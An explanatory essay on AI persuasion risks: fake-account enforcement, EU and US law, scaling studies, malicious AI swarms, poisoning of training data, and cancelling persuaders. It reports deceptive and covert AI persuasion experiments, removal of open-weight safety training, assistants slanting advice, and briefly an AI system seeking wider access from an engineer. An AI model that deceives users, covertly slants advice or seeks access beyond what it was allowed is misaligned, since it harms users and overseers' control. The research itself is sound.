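Social media companies look for fake accounts mostly by their behaviour, such as many accounts registering from one place or posting at the same time. This works whether a person or an AI writes the posts. Meta reported removing a billion fake accounts from Facebook in the first three months of 2025. It blocks most fakes soon after they register, but it estimated that about 3% of its monthly users were still fake.

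New accounts are also cheap. Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tracked the online market for fake account verification in the year to July 2025. A phone number that could pass a platform's text-message check cost an average of 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in Britain, but almost $5 in Japan, where SIM cards are harder to get. Raising the price could do more to stop large numbers of AI personas than detecting what they write, and the Japanese figure suggests that governments can raise it. But stricter checks also make life harder for dissidents and others with good reasons to stay anonymous.

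Platforms are worse at detecting a few careful accounts than thousands of crude ones. The Reddit moderators, for example, learned of the Zurich experiment only when the researchers told them. Platforms can also make it harder for users to tell which accounts are genuine. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that had once shown an account was genuine.

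Enforcement against fake accounts protects public discussion from impostors. It can't prevent persuasion or deception by a chatbot that operates under its own name, so it becomes less relevant as people move from public posts to private conversations with AI.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. But the ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

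An adviser that talked people into ruinous investments could meet those conditions. The hidden persuasion in the eight-week experiment almost certainly wouldn't, because slightly changing someone's opinion about basic income does them no significant harm. The ban is therefore poorly suited to influence that has a trivial effect on each person but matters across a whole country.

The Act's transparency duties are easier to apply because nobody has to prove harm. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A bank can still tell its chatbot never to admit that it is an AI, but customers must be informed some other way. People who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. People who publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose its origin, unless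 a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. That exception covers most professional campaign material.

Developers must also put machine-readable marks on what their systems generate. A deal that EU lawmakers reached in May 2026 gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, so this requirement has no track record yet.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to show that they meet the Act's requirements. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must assess, which is probably why the subject reappeared in OpenAI's 2026 document. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies still have to comply with the Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who don't.

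American law has more gaps. Since 2019, California has banned using bots to mislead people about the bots' identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A newer Californian law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which OpenAI's document describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Many separate frauds would not clearly meet that description, even if each one cost a family its savings.

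Laws also depend on authorities being able to find and punish offenders. Investigators traced the fake Biden phone call in New Hampshire to a political consultant, and a federal regulator fined him $6 million, although a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. Fines and criminal charges are much less of a threat to a foreign government or a scam compound in Myanmar.

### Should the main defences be outside the model?

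Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who examined the 78 election deepfakes, think developers can't do most of this work. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they give the example of someone asking a model for a persuasive email. The text may be identical whether the sender links to a real shop or a fake login page, so the model can't distinguish marketing from fraud. A model that refused every request a criminal might make would be useless to everyone else.

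Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong where the harm would happen, such as in email filters and banks' checks on payments. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) adds that defenders can use AI too, and that such defences keep working when an attacker switches models. Britain's falling losses to impersonation are good evidence for their view, since banks reduced them without making any model safer.

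But a model often has more information than it did in the email example. An operator might tell a chatbot to pose as a trauma counsellor and change a stranger's mind, or a user might ask for help with a campaign to discredit a politician through fake accounts. The request makes the deception plain in both cases, and refusing it does almost no harm to legitimate users. GPT-5.2 usually declined to promote conspiracy theories when researchers told it to, so developers can train models to refuse such requests if they want to.

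The argument is also stronger for some harms than for others. Stealing money requires a payment, and running many personas requires accounts, so someone can check them. But when a person asks their assistant about a ballot measure and the answer changes their mind, no bank or email filter can intervene before they vote. The only defences outside the model are then the person's own knowledge, other sources of information and perhaps a warden.

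### Who slips through?

The strongest objection to relying on developers is that anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without them. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that releasing a model's weights may let people remove its safeguards. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. The developer can't switch off downloaded copies, and the EU can fine the company that released the model but can't recall them.

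Some other safeguards don't constrain a company that runs an assistant, because the company itself writes the hidden instructions, does the monitoring and decides what to test.

| Safeguard | Against someone misusing a commercial model | Against someone running an open-weight model | Against the company behind an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Useful if the developer acts on them | Weak, because users can retrain the model | Weak, because the company can change its instructions later |
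| Refusals and monitoring by the developer | Useful, but people can switch to another model | None | None |
| Disclosure and provenance marks | Partial | Easy to remove | Little use, because users already know it is AI |
| A warden for the listener | Promising | Promising | Promising if someone else supplies it |
| Action against fake accounts | Useful on social media | Useful on social media | None |
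| Checks by banks | Good against diverted payments | Good against diverted payments | Little use |
| Law | Useful if investigators can find the person | Useful if investigators can find the person | Potentially strong, but someone has to prove the slant |

The table is based on each safeguard working alone, but attackers usually face several. A fraudster with an open-weight model still needs a social media account and a bank that will accept the money. Defences that don't depend on the model therefore matter most against such fraudsters, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

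The company behind an assistant faces far fewer obstacles. But it has a known address and a lot of money to lose, so the law is a bigger threat to it than to an anonymous propagandist. Evidence is hard to get. EU rules require a company to tell users that its assistant is an AI, but not which side it has told the assistant to favour. Outside audits and wardens could both miss honest but one-sided advice given only to selected people, so regulators would also need access to the assistant's instructions, its training and a sample of real conversations.

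## Would stronger or more numerous AI systems overcome the present limits?

Greater skill alone probably wouldn't overcome the present limits. Ten times as much computing power adds perhaps a point or two to a model's effect on a 0 to 100 attitude scale, and people can read only so many arguments in a short chat. AI systems seem more likely to exceed these limits if people spend months with an assistant they trust, or if only one side of a dispute can speak through it. Large networks of coordinated fake accounts could matter too, but so far this concern rests more on theory than on evidence.

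### Bigger models and better training

The models in the 707-issue experiment differed more than ten-thousandfold in the computing power used in their initial training. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain in persuasion of 1.59 points. The gain was 1.83 points among models they had post-trained identically. Among commercial models it was only 0.32 points, and the true gain could easily be zero. GPT-4o, for example, was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both thought to be considerably larger.

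If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.59 points, raising a model's effect from 10 points to 20 would take about two million times as much. A gain that large would have to come from another source. The obvious candidate is post-training, which made one version of GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive than another. The researchers' method of picking the most persuasive of several replies probably understates what a determined developer could achieve, because it chose only among replies that used the same persuasion strategy and so could not switch to a better one.

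An earlier experiment had suggested that the gains from size would soon stop. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) showed Americans single messages of about 200 words written by 24 models. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then among the best models available, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, probably less than a fortieth of their size. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they more reliably wrote coherently and stuck to the assigned subject and side. The best models already did this perfectly, so the researchers expected persuasion to reach a ceiling of about 12 points, or somewhat more for models trained to persuade.

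That estimate applied only to single messages, and conversations have since proved much more persuasive. The models that beat human experts in 2025 and 2026 moved opinion by about 13 points, slightly more than the 11.8 points for the best model in the 707-issue experiment. The issues and instructions differed, so this comparison is weak evidence about the trend.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive, but their two experiments support this only weakly. Both experiments tested Grok 4, so their results can be compared through it. Its persuasive effect on the minimum wage was 12.7 percentage points in August 2025 and 10.7 in November, when the experiment had a different design. Relative to Grok 4, the newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models were on average about three percentage points more persuasive than the ones they replaced.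 A rough calculation puts the margin of error on that gain at about four points.

### Is there a ceiling?

AI beat the debaters largely by writing more, and that advantage can't grow much in a text chat. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. If the number of claims explains the whole drop, and each doubling adds the same amount, an AI that made 74 claims might gain only about another 2.6 points.

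AI systems could produce more text, but people would still have to read it. The unrestricted AI wrote roughly 1,900 words in a typical conversation, and the median conversation in the study lasted 14 minutes. That is about 135 words a minute, during which the person was also typing replies. At twice that rate, the text would arrive faster than most people read. Further gains in persuasion would need longer conversations or better arguments, and message for message the AI was only as persuasive as the coached debaters.

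Repeating the slowed-down test with each new generation of models would therefore be a good way to detect a change. If a model limited to 50 words every 90 seconds beat coached champions by several points, its arguments would have become better than human ones, and reading speed would no longer be much of a limit.

In the 707-issue experiment, the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training shifted the attitudes of people who initially disagreed by an estimated 26.5 points, and most of them could have moved much further on the scale. Some theories of communication hold that people can be persuaded only so far, whatever the argument, but nobody has measured where such a limit would lie.

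### Are people too wary to be talked into anything?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives one reason to expect a limit on persuasion in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. Listening to other people is useful only if it helps the listener more often than it hurts. Ancestors who let any stranger talk them into harming themselves would have done badly, so evolution should have left us with ways to check what we hear against what we know and to judge who is saying it. Experience then sharpens these checks. If this is right, a short exchange with an untrusted source shouldn't often change how people act on important matters, however fluent the source is.

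The argument is good, and it fits the long record of propaganda falling short of its aims, but it only covers untrusted sources. The same habits that make someone hang up on a stranger should make them listen to an adviser that has usually been right, and many people now see their AI assistant as that kind of adviser. A more capable assistant would be right more often, so people's wariness would protect them less when the assistant did mislead them.

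Jones and colleagues had students discuss quiz questions with an AI adviser, and the results show which checks on its influence work. When the AI disagreed with them and nobody revealed the correct answer, students switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, so they did weigh its arguments. They were also much harder to persuade when the AI stated an answer without discussing it.

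They were worse at judging the source. Their trust started high and fell only if they learned the correct answers. In a later experiment, everyone learned the correct answers, but people still followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

People are also poor at noticing individual falsehoods. In the contest between AI and human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied. People seem to become wary only if they find out fairly soon that advice was bad, and bad pension advice may take decades to show. Wariness would have failed more completely if people had kept following an adviser after repeatedly seeing it proved wrong, with their own money at stake.

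### Acting against one's own interest

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think trained humans are already close to the limit of what anyone can do at this task, so a more capable AI would have little room to do better.

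They think other people overlook self-interest. Some tests of dangerous persuasion only asked participants whether they believed a claim. Others asked them to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without pressure from an AI. Neither kind of test is much evidence of whether an AI could talk someone into a dangerous act.

By that standard, the best-known results since then do not refute the prediction. AI raised three times as much extra money as professional canvassers, but the donations came out of a £1 bonus and went to a children's charity. The petition experiments measured real actions, but mostly by people who already supported the cause. Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear link in those experiments between changing people's attitudes and getting them to act, so a 13-point shift in opinion is also a poor guide to what people could be persuaded to do.

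The quiz experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues comes closer. Participants could win money for correct answers, and a deceptive AI lowered their accuracy more than deceptive humans did. But the human persuaders had no special training, and the quiz takers did not know they were acting against their interests.

Whether that counts depends on whom the prediction covers, which matters more than any of the numbers. If it covers only people who know they are harming themselves, it will probably hold, because hardly anyone can persuade people to do that. But that would be little comfort, since swindlers make harmful choices look good. If it also covers people who have been deceived about what is good for them, the fair comparison is between AI and experienced con artists, and nobody has published one.

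*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) shows that beliefs about AI can cost people money. It adapts Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a person may give up a guaranteed reward because a predictor might have foreseen the choice. More than 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own future behaviour. This roughly tripled their odds of giving up the reward and reduced earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%. The experiment doesn't test the prediction, because the AI didn't try to persuade anyone, but it suggests a weakness that a persuader could use.

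AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects this whole way of arguing. It predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that present judgments about what it can't do will no longer matter. That could well happen in fields where AI is limited by a lack of skill. The prediction is less convincing where the limit lies in the listener, because more skill may not help there, just as it doesn't help anyone call a fair coin toss. A far more capable system might still get around that limit by choosing better targets or by becoming the adviser everyone consults.

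A decisive test would give participants a sum they cared about, say £200, and have AI systems and experienced salespeople try to talk them into a plainly worse deal. Researchers would repay any losses afterwards. If the AI succeeded much more often than the salespeople, the prediction would be wrong.

### Thousands of accounts that seem independent

Greater numbers may matter more than greater skill. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how many people see a piece of online content varies far more than how strongly it affects each of them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026) that AI could supply those numbers. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep their own identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions, and need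 little human supervision. It can also operate on several platforms at once.

The argument is more about faked agreement than clever messages. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and twenty people who reached a view separately are better evidence than one person repeating it twenty times. Suppose 20 real people comment on a local ballot measure and split evenly. If a swarm adds 10 supportive comments, two-thirds of the thread favours the measure, even if none of the added comments is persuasive. A swarm could also post under articles and videos that are already popular, so it wouldn't need to attract its own audience.

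Fake approval does have some effect. In an experiment on a news-sharing site, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments a single false upvote, which raised their final ratings by 25% on average. False downvotes had no lasting effect, because other users corrected them. But changing how people rate a comment is very different from changing how they vote in an election.

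There is much less evidence of actual swarms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes them from simple botnets and from groups of fake personas that human operators still largely direct. Most influence campaigns that AI companies have exposed belong in those older categories. The closest to a swarm may be the commercial service that let Claude run its fake political personas, and none of their posts went viral.

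Schroeder and colleagues say the harms they describe depend on platforms continuing to reward coordinated posting, and that better detection would reduce them. But searching for copied text or suspiciously regular posting times becomes less useful as the accounts look more human.

Propagandists can also target AI training data instead of human readers. A pro-Kremlin network known as Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. If this worked, a propagandist could influence people through assistants they already trust. The websites are good evidence of the intention, but they don't show how much they change chatbots' answers.

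It would be a sign that swarms had overcome the shortage of attention if accounts that no person was directing gathered large, genuine followings, and if the people who saw them became wrong about what their neighbours think. Researchers could measure those errors by comparing people's guesses about public opinion with proper polls. Counting fake accounts wouldn't reveal either change.

### Months of conversation

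The effect of a persuasive conversation fades, but an assistant can have another one. If each monthly conversation moved someone by 10 points and 40% of the shift lasted until the next, the total shift just after each conversation would eventually approach 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. With weekly conversations and the same rate of fading, it would approach 50 points, which is hard to believe. This calculation assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, but people who hear the same case every week probably get bored or annoyed.

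Nobody has properly tested whether longer contact with an AI increases its influence. The eight-week experiment with covert persuasion found no build-up from week to week, but its chatbot said very little about the subject. Students who talked to an AI adviser had high trust in it from the start, so time may do little to increase trust. If so, longer contact would matter mainly because it gives the assistant more opportunities to influence people.

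Memory could make those opportunities more valuable. An assistant with a record of a year of conversations could avoid arguments its user had already rejected, and could bring up pensions in the week the user changed jobs. Personal data added little to persuasion in the 707-issue experiment, but that test used only a few facts about each person. The persuaders in the contest with human experts were also strangers to their listeners, whereas messages from friends can be unusually effective.

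An experiment could settle much of this. For six months, one group would use an assistant with memory and another would use the same assistant without it, with both assistants openly arguing for the same policy. If people's opinions kept moving after the first few weeks, persuasion would look harder to contain, and harder still if the group with memory moved steadily further than the other.

### When every side has a persuader

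If both parties in an election have equally good chatbots, their efforts might cancel out. The evidence for this is reasonably good when people hear both sides together. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models argue for different answers to a question about a text that the human judges couldn't read. A program checked the debaters' quotations against the text. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

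Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2010) found in *Dynamic Public Opinion* that opposing messages tended to offset each other when people received them together, but that the more recent one usually had more influence when days or weeks separated them. Similarly, in the conspiracy experiments, a debunking conversation straight after a misleading one left people believing the conspiracy theory less than they had at the start. With rival persuaders, opinion may therefore depend on who spoke last, which in an election would favour whoever can reach voters in the final days.

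*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) simulates persuasion in small social networks made up entirely of AI agents. With one persuader, the agents generally moved towards its position. With two opposing persuaders, average opinion stayed much closer to the underlying model's initial leaning. But in the GPT-4o simulations, 58% of all the agents being persuaded started out neutral and then swung back and forth, about three times the share with a single persuader. This is weak evidence about people, who are not copies of one model, but it shows that a stable average can hide a lot of movement by individuals.

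Opposing campaigns also need to reach similar numbers of people to cancel out. Suppose each side's chatbot moves the opinions of the voters it talks to by 10 points, but one side reaches 40% of voters and the other 10%. If the effects add up, average opinion moves three points towards the side that reaches more people. If both chatbots become twice as persuasive, it moves six points. Equal improvements in AI would then widen that side's advantage.

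Cheap AI could instead help small charities and grassroots groups catch up with richer rivals, as Hackenburg and colleagues note. But they add that even if all users had equal access, suppliers would still hold power because they can decide which positions their models can be used to promote. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that honest swarms could offset malicious ones, because honest campaigners can't impersonate people and outrage tends to spread further than civil argument. They seem right about impersonation, but how far outrage spreads depends on how each platform ranks posts.

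Competition between persuaders can protect public debates fairly well and still do nothing in private exchanges, where there may be nobody to argue the other side. Examples include a fraudster courting a victim, an assistant quietly favouring one pension, and an AI system asking an engineer for wider access.

Campaigns could test how well opposing AI persuasion cancels out in elections by using persuasive chatbots in randomly chosen districts. If one side gained several points where its rival had no comparable system, and the gain disappeared where both had one, equal access would be cancelling the advantage. If the gain remained where both had one, the cause would probably be something other than the quality of the AI, such as control of the channel.
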